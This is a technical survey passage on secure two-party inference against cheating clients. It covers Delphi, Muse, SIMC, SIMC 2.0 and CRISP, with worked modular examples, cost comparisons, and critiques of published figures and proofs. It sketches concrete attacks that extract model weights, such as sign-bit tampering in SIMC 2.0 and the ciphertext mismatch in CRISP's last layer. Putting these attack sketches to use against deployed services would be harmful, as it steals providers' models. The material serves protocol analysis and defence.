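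An attacker learns something from an abort only when the abort's probability depends on the other party's secret, as with the sabotaged sign wire, the disagreeing copies and the consistency check. The server learns nothing when a client loses its connection or fails to open a ruined row in an authenticated garbled circuit. A proof of security with abort has to rule out such leaks, since the simulator must reproduce the aborts without knowing the secret.

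A protocol proven secure with abort is still open to denial of service, because the definition lets either party quit early. A client can let the server do all the encrypted computation and garbling in Delphi's preprocessing phase, then disconnect and repeat this. A server can end every session before the client gets its answer. Neither party learns anything it shouldn't, so the protocol counts as secure.

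A stronger guarantee, identifiable abort, lets the honest parties agree on at least one cheater when a protocol produces no output. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues report that known protocols with this property are substantially less efficient, and propose a weaker version in which parties selectively reveal inputs they had committed to. With only two parties, an honest client already knows who sent a bad message, but it has no way to prove this to others without exposing its data. Revealing a medical scan to show that the server cheated would defeat the purpose of private inference.

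### Cases in real software

The documented cases come from digital signature software. In threshold signing, several parties each hold part of a key, such as the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and sign together without assembling it. Trail of Bits' *Don’t overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) describes a flaw in an implementation that the security firm could not yet name. The software reused its slow transfers after a failed check, so a malicious participant could learn a few secret bits in each run and eventually recover the signing key.

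Trail of Bits blames a gap between theory and practice. The papers on OT extension acknowledge the leak and choose parameters that make a single run safe, but they do not say clearly whether the setup can be reused after someone cheats. Most of the libraries the firm examined report something like "correlation check failed" and leave the programmer to decide what to do. Only one warned that the failure might be an attack and that the user should not run the protocol again.

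A year later, the same kind of flaw appeared in Taurus's multi-party-sig library. According to OSV's *GHSA-7f6p-phw2-8253* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, researchers at Coinbase reported that a malicious participant could extract a bit of another participant's secret if the software reused the setup. NIST's workshop slides *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023) show another attack that extracts a wallet key bit by bit. The recommended defence is to follow the original paper's instructions and not sign again after a failure.

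A private inference service could easily repeat this mistake. Its customers return often, so reusing the setup saves time, and programmers routinely make software retry after an error.

There appears to be no published case of either attack against private inference software. This is only weak evidence that such software is safe, because much of it is not claimed to resist these attacks and holds little worth stealing. *FOBNN* (2024), for example, builds private inference from garbled circuits and OT and assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Lehmkuhl and colleagues warn in the notes to Delphi's published code that it is an academic prototype, has not had a careful code review, and is not ready for production use.

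## Muse: binding the client to its shares

Muse modifies Delphi so that a client can no longer alter its shares unnoticed. Srinivasan and colleagues published it together with the share-shifting attack, and it was the first private inference protocol designed for client-malicious security.

Delphi is a good starting point because its garbled circuits already protect the online phase against a malicious client, so only the preprocessing phase still needs to be secured. In *Don't Eject the Impostor*, Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues note that garbled circuits are fairly easy to secure against a malicious evaluator, which in Delphi is the client, but that securing them against a malicious garbler adds much more overhead. CrypTFlow2 would have been harder to adapt because, as Fang and colleagues point out, almost every operation in its comparison protocol would need an extra check on the client.

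### A secret multiple of each share

Muse attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each number that the client must later enter into a circuit. The MAC equals the number multiplied by a secret key that only the server knows, so the client cannot work out the right MAC for a different number.

The tags work properly only with a prime modulus, so the Delphi example now uses 101 instead of 100. The weight is still 3, the client's mask 40 and the server's random number 17. The client's share *y* is 3 × 40 + 17 = 137, which now wraps to 36. If the key is 23, the tag is 23 × 36 = 828, which wraps to 20.

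The client must not see the whole tag, because it could divide 20 by 36 (modulo 101) and get the key. The parties therefore hold additive shares of the tag, say 65 for the client and 56 for the server. The client's entry is valid if the two tag shares add up to the key times the number entered:

| What the client does | Number entered | Client's tag share | Server's tag share | Sum | 23 × number entered |
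|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 36 | 65 | 56 | 20 | 20 |
| Lowers its share by 10 | 26 | 65 | 56 | 20 | 93 |
| Lowers its share by 10 and guesses the right tag share | 26 | 37 | 56 | 93 | 93 |

In general, a client that changes its share by β and its tag share by β′ escapes detection only if

β′ = α × β (mod *p*),

where α is the key and *p* is the modulus. If *p* is prime and β is not zero, exactly one key satisfies this equation. The server picks the key at random, so the client succeeds with probability 1/*p*, or 1 in 101 here. Xu and colleagues give the bound as 2 to the power −⌊log₂ *p*⌋. For the 44-bit prime in their experiments, that is at most about one in 8.8 trillion. More computing power doesn't help the client, because nothing it holds narrows down the key.

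With a modulus of 100, the client could change its share by 50. Modulo 100, the key times 50 is 0 if the key is even and 50 if it is odd, so the client would pass the check half the time. Processors compute faster with a modulus that is a power of two, but it has the same weakness. Brüggemann and colleagues use powers of two in their protocols and carry out the checks with a larger modulus, which has extra bits for security.

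Muse assumes that the server follows the protocol, so only the client's numbers need tags, and the server can choose the key and keep it. Xu and colleagues note that in a fully malicious protocol the parties have to secret-share the key so that neither knows it.

### Authenticated linear layers

The server can produce the tags during the encrypted computation that Delphi already performs in preprocessing. Xu and colleagues describe this step for SIMC, a later protocol that keeps Muse's design for linear layers. Applied to the example, it works as follows:

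1. The client encrypts its mask, 40, and sends the ciphertext with a proof that it is well formed.
2. The server computes 3 × 40 + 17 on the ciphertext, as in Delphi. It also computes the encrypted tag, 23 × (3 × 40 + 17), and subtracts its own random tag share of 56.
3. The client decrypts the two results and holds 36 and 65.

The server now has to multiply the encrypted mask by both the weights and the weights times the key. Xu and colleagues identify these two multiplications as the most computationally demanding part of the linear layers.

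The masks also need tags. In the attack on Delphi, the client encrypted 70 as its mask for the next layer but entered 60 into the circuit. The server can prevent this by multiplying the encrypted 70 by its key to make a tag for the mask. According to Fang and colleagues, Muse checks both what the client enters into each non-linear layer and what it carries from there into the next linear layer.

The zero-knowledge proof in step 1 convinces the server that the ciphertext is valid and that the client knows the number inside, without revealing that number. Without this proof, a client could send a ciphertext with far too much noise. The server's computation adds more noise, by an amount that depends on the weights, so the client could learn something about the weights from whether the reply still decrypts correctly, which would be another selective failure. The client's encryption keys could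 also be malformed, so in the procedure Xu and colleagues describe, the parties generate them once in a joint protocol that is secure against a malicious client.

The client's proof also lets the simulator in the security proof recover the client's input. The simulator extracts the mask, 40, from the client's proof, then subtracts it from the 45 the client later sends to get the input, 5.

### Releasing labels only for a valid share

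The parties have to check the tag without revealing the client's share to the server. If the server saw the share, 36, it could solve 3*r* + 17 = 36 (modulo 101) and find the mask, 40. It could then recover the client's input from the masked message in the online phase.

Ordinary oblivious transfer can't do this, because the client can get the labels for 26 as easily as those for 36. In their slides, Srinivasan and colleagues replace it with conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS), which releases a secret to one party only if that party's hidden input meets a condition. In Muse, the secrets are the garbled-circuit labels, and the condition is that the client's input is the share the protocol gave it.

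A simplified version with small numbers shows how this can work. Take the wire for the bit worth 4 in the client's share. The server's label for 0 on this wire is 12, and its label for 1 is 80. The label the client should receive is

12 + bit × (80 − 12).

The client knows the bit and the server knows the labels, so they compute this on additive shares. The number 36 is 32 + 4, so the bit is 1 and the client receives 80.

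To make the release conditional, the parties also compute an error by adding the tag shares and subtracting the product of the key and the number that the client's bits represent. For 36, the error is 20 − 20 = 0. For 26, it is 20 − 93 = −73, which wraps to 28. The server picks a secret random number for each wire, say 31, and the joint computation adds 31 times the error to the label. An honest client still gets 80. A client that enters 26 (16 + 8 + 2) has a 0 on this wire and should get 12, but it gets 12 + 31 × 28, which wraps to 72. Because the client doesn't know the 31, it can't learn anything about either label from the 72.

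A failed check therefore reveals nothing about the weights. Whether a check fails depends only on the client's own changes and the random key, so the client learns only that one guess at the key was wrong. Unlike aborts that reveal a bit of a secret, repeated failures can't help the client learn about the model.

### Faster multiplication triples

The parties can add shared numbers on their own, but they need extra preparation to multiply a hidden bit by a hidden label difference. The standard tool is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers *A* and *B* and their product *C*, all held as additive shares.

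Suppose the parties want to multiply a bit of 1 by the label difference of 68, and have prepared *A* = 10, *B* = 30 and *C* = 300, which wraps to 98. They reveal the differences 1 − 10 = −9 and 68 − 30 = 38. These give nothing away, because *A* and *B* are random and the parties use them only once. The product is then

*C* + (−9) × *B* + 38 × *A* + (−9) × 38 = 98 − 270 + 380 − 342 = −134,

which wraps to 68, as it should. Each party can compute its share of this sum alone, since it only has to multiply its shares of *A* and *B* by numbers that both parties know. The triples carry tags as well, so the client can't lie about its part of the differences without guessing the key.

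The parties need a very large number of triples because a network has many ReLUs, each ReLU takes two numbers from the client, and each number has dozens of bits. One test in Muse's published code generates ten million triples.

Triples take less work to generate when one party is known to follow the protocol. In a procedure that Xu and colleagues describe for this setting, the client encrypts its random shares of *A* and *B* and proves that the ciphertexts are valid. The server operates on the ciphertexts to compute the product and all the tags, keeps a random share of each, and returns the rest for the client to decrypt. The client doesn't check the server's work, which it would need to do if the server could also be malicious. Srinivasan and colleagues report that Muse's own procedure for generating triples is 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier techniques.

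### Trying the attack again

To cancel a ReLU in Delphi, a client subtracts 10 from its share on the way into the circuit and 10 from the mask that the circuit adds. In Muse, the client could try this in several ways:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Enter 26 instead of the share, 36 | The tag is wrong, so the client gets useless labels |
| Encrypt 70 as the next mask but enter 60 | The tag is wrong, so the client gets useless labels |
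| Encrypt 60 and also enter 60 | The check passes, but the circuit adds 60 and the next layer removes 60, so nothing has shifted |
| Return altered output labels from the circuit | The server can't decode them |

The client can still choose its input and its masks, but the masks cancel out. It can no longer raise a negative hidden value above zero and then lower it again. SIMC also verifies the client's inputs, and Fang and colleagues say that the attack published with Muse is infeasible against it.

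The checks should also stop SEEK, though a service that returns only labels would have to extend them to the shares the client enters into the last comparison.

Guessing the key is impractical at realistic sizes. With a 44-bit prime and 1,000 attempts a day, a client would need about 24 million years on average to get one altered share accepted. Black-box extraction remains possible because it uses only permitted queries.

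### Time and communication

Srinivasan and colleagues compared Muse with Delphi and Overdrive on the MiniONN paper's convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Overdrive is a generic protocol that can compute any arithmetic function and remains secure if either party cheats.

| Phase | Muse compared with Delphi | Muse compared with Overdrive |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | about 2.2 times slower | about 21 times faster |
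| Online | about 2.2 times slower | about 8.6 times faster |

In the slides' charts, Overdrive takes at most about 2,500 seconds for preprocessing and 70 seconds for the online phase. By these ratios, Muse took at most about two minutes for preprocessing and eight seconds for the online phase. Srinivasan and colleagues published instructions with the code for running the client and server on separate machines, with eight processor threads for the online phase and six for generating triples.

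Overdrive also protects the client from a malicious server, so some of Muse's advantage over it comes from offering a weaker guarantee. That guarantee is reasonable for a client who trusts the server to follow the protocol, but a client who doesn't would still need something like Overdrive.

Communication is a much bigger problem than computing time. The slides put Muse's communication at 20 times Delphi's. The online phase uses only 1.4 times as much as the equivalent semi-honest protocol, so nearly all the extra data must come from preprocessing. Most of it comes from the ReLUs. Xu and colleagues attribute almost 99% of Muse's communication to non-linear layers, and give the number of bits for one ReLU as

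2*d*λ + 190κλ + 232κ²,

where *d* is the number of AND gates in the circuit, λ is the security parameter and κ is the number of bits in the modulus. The first term is the garbled circuit itself. With λ = 128 and κ = 44, the other two come to about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes. A whole garbled circuit for a 32-bit ReLU takes about 4 kilobytes, so most of the data goes into making sure that the client enters the right numbers.

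At that rate, a network with 50,000 ReLUs needs at least 9.5 gigabytes for each inference, which takes almost 13 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. The 2.2-fold slowdown in preprocessing therefore depends on a fast connection. On a slow one, where most of the time goes into sending data, the slowdown would approach 20 times. The parties can do the preprocessing before the client has anything to classify, which helps a customer who sends an occasional scan but not one who sends scans all day, since each inference uses up its own preprocessing.

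Some of the published figures for Muse disagree. According to the slides, Muse uses 4.6 times less bandwidth than existing alternatives, while the abstract gives 2 to 3.6 times less than earlier protocols that defend against malicious clients. Xu and colleagues put Muse's computation and communication each at no less than 15 times Delphi's, and Fang and colleagues put them at about 15 times. The communication estimates are close to the factor of 20 in the slides, but the computation estimates are hard to reconcile with a measured slowdown of 2.2 times. Both of these later papers were presenting faster alternatives to Muse.

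Later work reduced Muse's communication first. SIMC, built by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, needs 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse on the same benchmarks, according to its *Artifact Appendix*.

### Limits of the design and the code

Muse does not protect the client against a server that sabotages its garbled circuits. Srinivasan and colleagues focus on cheating clients partly because clients can easily remain anonymous. Brüggemann and colleagues add that a provider has a reputation to protect. In their example, an online shop sends its customers' details to a credit-scoring service. A dishonest shop could threaten the provider's business by stealing the model, so the provider has good reason to want Muse's checks. But Muse gives no extra protection to the shop's customers, whose details are at stake if the provider cheats.

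Muse also makes denial of service somewhat worse, since each run that a client abandons after preprocessing costs the server more than in Delphi.

The protocol supports any convolutional network whose activation function is ReLU. Extending it to other activations seems possible in principle, because garbled circuits can compute other functions and the label check depends on the client's numbers, not on the function the circuit computes. Extending it to language models would be much harder, because their attention layers multiply hidden values by each other instead of by weights the server knows.

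Srinivasan and colleagues warn that several components needed for full security are incomplete in their prototype code, although they say that the missing parts don't affect the benchmarks. Their instructions are for benchmarking the linear layers, garbling, triple generation and label release separately. An end-to-end version is on a separate branch, which they had not merged because of bugs. The timings are therefore decent evidence of the design's running time, but deploying this code as it stands would not provide the security that the paper proves.

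## SIMC and its successors: cheaper checks on the client

Most of Muse's communication goes into checking the client's share at every ReLU. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lets the client enter any share and checks everything once, just before the server reveals the result. It uses 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times as fast.

### Output labels as one-time pads

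In SIMC, the two parties enter their shares into a garbled circuit by ordinary oblivious transfer. The circuit adds the shares and outputs the bits of the hidden value and of its ReLU. The client gets one label for each of these bits, without knowing whether it stands for 0 or 1.

The parties then need shares of the hidden value's tag. SIMC avoids multiplying the value by the server's key inside the circuit, because the number of gates needed would grow with the square of the number of bits. It instead uses the labels as one-time pads, random strings that hide a message from anyone who doesn't have them. The client holds the label for 1 only if the bit is 1, so the server can encrypt one number with each label, and the client can decrypt only the number that matches the bit.

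Suppose the hidden value is 5 (101 in binary), the key is 23 and the modulus is 101, as in the Muse example. For each bit, the server picks a random number, locks it with the label for 0, and locks the same number plus 23 with the label for 1.

| Bit worth | Value of the bit | Locked with the label for 0 | Locked with the label for 1 | Client opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 63 | 63 |
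| 2 | 0 | 71 | 94 | 71 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 32 | 32 |

The client multiplies each number by the place value of its bit and adds the results to get 4 × 63 + 2 × 71 + 32 = 426, which wraps to 22. The server does the same with its random numbers and negates the sum to get −311, which wraps to 93. The two shares sum to 115, which is 23 × 5. The parties use the labels for the ReLU's output in the same way to get shares of the output and of its tag.

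The client uses the first bit of each label to choose which of the two locked numbers to open. The server assigns these bits at random, so they don't reveal the hidden value.

SIMC still needs oblivious transfer that is secure against a cheating receiver. A client that obtained both labels for its input wires could evaluate the circuit on two different inputs, open both numbers for some output bit, and subtract them to get the key.

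### One check for the whole network

The server checks the same two shares as in Muse. Xu and colleagues describe both checks, which SIMC 2.0 inherits from SIMC.

The first check is on the share that the client enters into the ReLU. The parties already hold a tag for the linear layer's output, and the garbled circuit gives them a second tag for whatever the client entered. If the hidden value is 5 and the client raises it by 10, the first tag is still 23 × 5, which wraps to 14, but the second is 23 × 15, which wraps to 42.

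The second check covers the share the client carries into the next linear layer. If the client subtracts the 10 again, the value goes back to 5 but its tag stays at 42, so the value times the key no longer equals the tag.

In an honest run, every comparison gives a difference of zero. The server picks a random multiplier for each difference and sends the multipliers to the client. Each party multiplies its shares of the differences by the multipliers and adds up the results, and the client sends its total to the server. If the two totals don't sum to zero, the server stops. Otherwise it sends its share of the scores. The client therefore sends only one number for the final check, however many layers the network has.

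The client sees the multipliers before it sends its total, so it could try to adjust the total to hide a change. For example, if it had changed a tag by 5, it could subtract 5 times the multiplier. To prevent this, the server multiplies the second type of difference by the square of the key, which the client doesn't know.

With a prime modulus, the client's errors pass the check only if the key solves an equation of degree three or lower, which has at most three solutions, or if the random multipliers cancel the errors, which is very unlikely. For the 44-bit prime that SIMC uses, the chance that errors pass is well below one in a trillion. As in Muse, a failed check reveals nothing useful about the weights.

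### How close SIMC comes to semi-honest cost

Xu and colleagues calculate that SIMC sends 11.92 kilobytes per ReLU. For a network with 50,000 ReLUs, that is about 600 megabytes, which would take about 48 seconds to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Muse would take almost 13 minutes. By their formulas, Muse sends about 16 times as much data per ReLU as SIMC, whereas Chandran and colleagues report more than 28 times as much. The formula for Muse gives a lower bound, which may explain the difference.

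SIMC doesn't always use less communication than the best semi-honest system, though its abstract claims better performance and its full title promises security "at Semi-Honest Cost". It needs about 30 times as much communication for a 44-bit ReLU as CrypTFlow2, published two years earlier, needs for a 32-bit one. An ordinary garbled circuit for a 32-bit ReLU needs about a third as much as SIMC.

The linear layers also have overhead. Fang and colleagues estimate that the tags roughly double the computation of a semi-honest protocol. SIMC's title reasonably describes how much it improves on Muse, but not its overhead compared with the best semi-honest protocols.

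The evidence for SIMC's speed comes from two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Under the instructions in its *Artifact Appendix*, the user runs each type of layer separately and adds up the times, so the totals leave out any overhead from connecting the layers.

A variant called SIMC++ moves most of the cryptographic work into a preprocessing phase, before the client has an input. Its online phase uses as many resources as Muse's, so all of its savings over Muse are in preprocessing.

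### SIMC 2.0: fewer rotations and smaller circuits

SIMC kept Muse's method for linear layers, which Xu and colleagues identified as the next bottleneck. The method packs thousands of numbers into one homomorphic ciphertext, so the server can multiply them all by weights at once. To add the products, the server must rotate the ciphertext so that different numbers line up, and these rotations are by far the slowest step.

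SIMC 2.0 avoids many rotations by leaving the additions until after decryption. Suppose the products are 6 and 20, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The server subtracts random masks of 50 and 71 and returns the ciphertext. The client decrypts 57 and 50 and adds them to get 6. The server adds its masks to get 20. These are shares of the correct sum, 26, computed without any rotations. The client learns nothing about the individual products because each has its own mask.

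For one row of 4,096 weights, this eliminates all 12 rotations and cuts the time from 14.4 to 1.6 milliseconds on a local network. Over the internet, the time falls only from 39.9 to 28.5 milliseconds, because the network delay stays the same.

For convolutions, the server adds up as many results as it can before rotating them. In the most favourable test, with 2,048 input channels and 1 × 1 filters, rotations fell from 61,140 to 480 and the time fell from 79.9 to 4.6 seconds, which is the 17.4-fold speedup reported in the abstract. With 5 × 5 filters, the speedup was only 1.7-fold.

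SIMC 2.0 also moves part of the ReLU out of the garbled circuit. The circuit outputs the hidden value and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive values and 0 otherwise, and the parties then multiply the two with a Beaver triple. This cuts the number of AND gates by about a third, from 249 to 161. The abstract reports a reduction "by about two thirds", which should read *to* about two thirds. Communication per ReLU falls by less than a quarter, from 11.92 to 9.21 kilobytes.

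These are the results for whole networks on a local network:

| Network | Time, SIMC | Time, SIMC 2.0 | Communication, SIMC | Communication, SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.1 s | 35.0 s | 4.27 GB | 3.04 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 434.8 s | 111.3 s | 29.50 GB | 21.00 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802.3 s | 186.5 s | 46.13 GB | 31.85 GB |

Communication is still a serious problem. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, sending the data for ResNet-18 would take about four minutes, far longer than the computation.

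The multiplication outside the circuit also gives the client a new way to cheat. If the client adds 1 to the masked sign bit that the parties reveal for this step, the parties multiply by 1 instead of 0 when the hidden value is negative. A hidden −4 passes through the ReLU as −4 instead of 0. The parties use the same false number to compute the tag, so the tag is valid for −4. Xu and colleagues describe no check on the revealed numbers in the ReLU step, and the two final checks they list would not catch this change. An implementation should also verify the tags of the revealed numbers, as is standard with authenticated triples. This would add little communication, because one random combination can cover all the revealed numbers.

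### CRISP: ReLU without a garbled circuit

Fang and colleagues concluded that the garbled circuit itself was the bottleneck, so in CRISP they replaced it with function secret sharing (FSS). In FSS, the parties share a function instead of a number. Each receives a key that reveals nothing about the function. When both apply their keys to the same public number, they get additive shares of the function's value at that number.

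The parties can't make the hidden value public, so they add a random offset that neither of them knows. Suppose the hidden value is 15 and the offset is 30. Each party sends its share of the hidden value plus its share of the offset, and both learn the sum, 45. The shared function compares the sum with the offset. It returns two coefficients, which are 1 and −30 if the sum is larger and 0 and 0 otherwise. The parties hold these coefficients as shares, so neither knows which pair it got. They multiply the first by 45 and add the second, which gives shares of 15. For a hidden value of −4, the sum would be 26, and both coefficients and the result would be 0.

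The parties compute the tags from the same public number, 45. With a key of 23, a second shared function returns 23 and −690 instead of 1 and −30, so the tag is 23 × 45 − 690 = 345, or 23 × 15. For the tag on the ReLU's input, the parties use 23 and −690 whatever the result of the comparison.

In the online phase, each party sends one 32-bit number per ReLU in a single exchange, for a total of 8 bytes instead of SIMC's 12 kilobytes.

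The comparison is slightly simplified and sometimes gives the wrong answer. With a modulus of 100 and an offset of 90, a hidden value of 15 gives 105, which wraps to 5. Because 5 is less than 90, the ReLU returns 0 instead of 15. The chance of this error is roughly the size of the hidden value divided by the modulus, or about one in 4,300 for a value of one million in 32-bit arithmetic. The effect on predictions seems small, since CRISP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.56%, compared with 81.61% without encryption.

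### Tags in the imaginary part

CRISP's other main change is in the linear layers, where it uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on complex numbers. Most applications of CKKS leave the imaginary part of each number empty, but Fang and colleagues put the tag there.

With a key of 23, the value 5 becomes 5 + 115j. Multiplying by a weight of 3 gives 15 + 345j, and 345 is still 23 times 15. The server therefore updates the value and its tag with one multiplication instead of two. The real and imaginary parts don't mix because the weights are real numbers. If the layer has a bias, the server has to add the bias to the real part and 23 times the bias to the imaginary part.

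In tests on fully connected layers, this reduced computing time by 25% to 67%. Fang and colleagues also calculate that it halves ciphertext storage. Communication in the tests hardly changed because both protocols send five ciphertexts per layer.

### Where the savings come from

The larger of the two benchmarks is the MiniONN network for CIFAR-10, which Muse and SIMC also used:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
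|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing communication | 4,063 MB | 78 MB |
| Preprocessing time | 32.8 s | 16.4 s |
| Online communication, linear layers | 135 MB | 135 MB |
| Online communication, non-linear layers | 2,109 MB | 1.36 MB |
| Online time, linear layers | 32.4 s | 20.9 s |
| Online time, non-linear layers | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |

Total online communication falls from 2,244 to 136 megabytes, and total online time from 34.5 to 22.4 seconds. FSS accounts for all the saving in communication, while almost all the saving in time comes from the linear layers.

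The test connection explains this difference. SIMC's non-linear layers exchanged 2,109 megabytes in 2.1 seconds, or about 8 gigabits per second, which is faster than most customers' connections. At 100 megabits per second, SIMC's online messages would take three minutes to send and CRISP's about 11 seconds. CRISP's advantage would therefore be much larger for an ordinary customer than in the reported times.

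Fang and colleagues state that CRISP needs about 2 kilobytes of communication for 2¹⁸ ReLUs. This is clearly wrong, because their own formula gives 8 bytes per ReLU, or about 2 megabytes. Their CIFAR-10 result fits the formula. Dividing SIMC's 2,109 megabytes by its 11.92 kilobytes per ReLU gives about 177,000 ReLUs, so CRISP's 1.36 megabytes is just under 8 bytes per ReLU. "Kilobytes" is probably a typo for "megabytes", and the corrected figure is still a very large reduction.

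### The attack on SIMC

Fang and colleagues also argue that SIMC can leak the model's weights if the server evaluates several inputs with the same garbled circuit. The first bit of an output label would then be the same whenever the hidden bit was the same, so a client could compare runs and work out the hidden values. Once it knew the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, it could find the weights by linear regression.

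However, SIMC doesn't reuse its circuits. In the version that Fang and colleagues reproduce, the server garbles a new circuit for each ReLU, with new labels and new random first bits. Reusable garbled circuits are a separate construction and would need their own security proof. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem arises only when someone adds particular optimisations. Some of the other optimisations they list remove the bit the client uses to determine which number to open. Removing it would stop SIMC from working correctly but would not reveal the weights.

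The experiment recovered the weights of a fully connected layer with a mean squared error below 0.0001, or a typical error of up to 0.01, which could be large for a weight of 0.05. More importantly, it shows only that regression works once the client has the hidden values, which is not in doubt. It is a useful warning to anyone modifying SIMC, but it doesn't break the published protocol.

### Shifts that a 32-bit check can miss

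CRISP's own checks have a more serious problem because CRISP works modulo 2³², which exposes them to the weakness of non-prime moduli. Muse and SIMC avoid this weakness by using a prime modulus.

If the client shifts a hidden value by 2³¹, half the modulus, the tag stays valid whenever the key is even. If the key is odd, the random multiplier in the final check still cancels the error half the time. A single such shift therefore escapes detection three times in four. The key is even in half of all runs, and in those runs the client can make any number of these shifts undetected.

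Such a shift helps the client because it reverses the sign of a hidden value. Modulo 100, the equivalent shift is 50, which turns a hidden −1 into 49. The ReLU leaves 49 unchanged, and subtracting 50 afterwards gives −1 again, so the client has cancelled the ReLU. CRISP's simplified comparison handles numbers this large correctly only about half the time, so the client would need to repeat its queries, and some runs would abort. A server could limit the attack by blocking clients after one failed check, but the check should protect much better than that.

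Fang and colleagues recognise the weakness. Their proof gives only lower bounds on the client's chance of success, but a security proof needs an upper bound. They point to the usual remedy of adding extra bits. With *s* extra bits, the chance of cheating successfully falls to about 2⁻ˢ.

The measurements don't appear to include this remedy. Fang and colleagues say they ran all cryptographic computations with 32-bit numbers, and 8 bytes per ReLU is exactly two such numbers. Adding 40 bits would raise the ReLUs' online communication on CIFAR-10 to about 3 megabytes, which hardly matters. The effect on the linear layers could be much greater, because the encryption would have to carry 72-bit values and tags, and CRISP's advantage in computing time comes mainly from these layers.

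It is also unclear how the tags work with CKKS. The final check requires a total of exactly zero, but CKKS results are only approximate. Fang and colleagues don't explain how the server tells an honest client's rounding errors from cheating. If the server accepted small non-zero totals, the protocol would need a new analysis of which changes a client could hide among them.

### A mismatch between ciphertexts

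The published protocol has another gap, which extra bits would not close. In each linear layer after the first, the client sends three ciphertexts. The first contains its shares of the values, the second contains its shares of the tags, and the third combines both as complex numbers. The server uses the first two to check that the tags match the values, but it multiplies the third by the weights. The client has to prove that it knows what each ciphertext contains, but not that the third agrees with the first two.

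In the middle of the network, the comparison at the next ReLU normally catches a mismatch, but no ReLU follows the last linear layer. A client can therefore add 1 to a hidden value in the combined ciphertext, leave the other two ciphertexts unchanged, and pass every check. This changes the scores by that hidden unit's outgoing weights, so the client can recover the weights by subtracting the scores from an honest run on the same input. Repeating this for each hidden unit reveals the whole last layer.

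The equations in Fang and colleagues' security proof allow the client to alter the combined ciphertext separately, but an error introduced this way in the last layer never appears in the total that the server checks. There seems to be a simple fix, which is for the server to compute the combined ciphertext itself by multiplying the encrypted tags by j and adding the result to the encrypted values. This would also save sending one ciphertext per layer.

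The same mismatch matters for a check that CRISP leaves out. The FSS method it builds on uses two consistency checks, one against altered shares and one against selective failures. Fang and colleagues drop the second, arguing that a selective-failure attack only tests whether all the values in a layer are zero, which is very unlikely for a layer's parameters, and that any false input will make the final check fail anyway.

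Neither reason is convincing. A selective failure attack can target hidden values as well as weights, and ReLU often sets hidden values to zero. Aborting doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker learns from whether the protocol aborts.

With the three ciphertexts, for example, the client can add 1 to one unit's hidden value in the combined ciphertext of a middle layer, then subtract its guess of that unit's outgoing weights from its shares at the next ReLU. The changes cancel and the run continues if every guess is correct. Otherwise the server almost always aborts, so whether it aborts depends on the weights. This attack is much less practical than the one on the last layer, because a unit usually has too many outgoing weights to guess at once. The missing check might not stop the attack, but the attack still contradicts the claim that leaving out protection against selective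 failures adds no risk.

### Who creates the keys

CRISP's preprocessing also depends on an assumption that Muse and SIMC don't need, about who generates the FSS keys and the random offset. The server can't generate them alone, even though the client-malicious model trusts it to follow the protocol, because it could subtract the offset from the public number and read every hidden value. The client can't either, because it would need the secret key for the tags.

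Fang and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, a partly trusted dealer, or a separate two-party protocol with malicious security. A dealer that colludes with either party would break the other's protection, so the first two options are no longer purely two-party inference. The third keeps the two-party setting, but generic protocols would have to run a pseudorandom generator inside the secure computation many times for every ReLU.

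The reported preprocessing probably doesn't include the work of creating the keys jointly. It uses 78 megabytes for about 177,000 ReLUs, or 440 bytes each, which is plausible for delivering finished keys but very little for creating them. The 50-fold saving in preprocessing communication therefore comes from comparing SIMC, which needs no dealer, with a protocol that leaves the demanding step of key creation to a dealer.

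### Other recent protocols

Other recent work uses FSS to protect against malicious parties in general, not just malicious clients. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds actively secure (maliciously secure) inference on a comparison function with built-in authentication. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) apply FSS with malicious security to transformers in their Mosformer system, and report online performance comparable to or better than that of leading semi-honest systems.

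If these results hold up, there will be less reason to trust the server just to save time. But the comparison has to include preprocessing, because FSS moves so much of the work there that the speed of the online phase is a poor measure of the total work.

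## Cheating clients and language models

Muse, SIMC and CRISP protect networks that classify images. Language models are harder to protect. They are transformers, which read text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which applies a small ordinary network to each token separately.

Transformers multiply hidden values by each other in attention, where softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. They also usually replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function. The model runs once for every token it generates, and each new token becomes part of the next input.

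### New protocols, same assumption

Two-party protocols for transformers still assume a client that follows the rules. Zhu and colleagues prove EncFormer secure only against semi-honest parties. *DegreeSpar* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), which speeds up inference by simplifying softmax and GELU, calls this the standard setting. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 assume malicious ones, and 3 are unclear.

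A malicious party that sends false numbers during private inference can compromise the privacy of the data. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, understates this risk by using the example of a party that refuses to send data, which stops the inference but leaves the data private.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a semi-honest protocol for mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only some for each token. A client could falsify both the hidden values and the choice of expert. Between layers, the client encrypts its share of the hidden values and sends it to the server, so it can shift them as in Gazelle. The client also holds a share of the list that marks the chosen expert, for example (0, 1, 0) for the second of three. The server multiplies each expert's weights by that expert's entry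 in the list and adds up the results. If the client adds 1 to the first entry in this example, the server computes with the sum of the first two experts' weights, which no permitted input would make it do.

### GELU, softmax and layer normalisation

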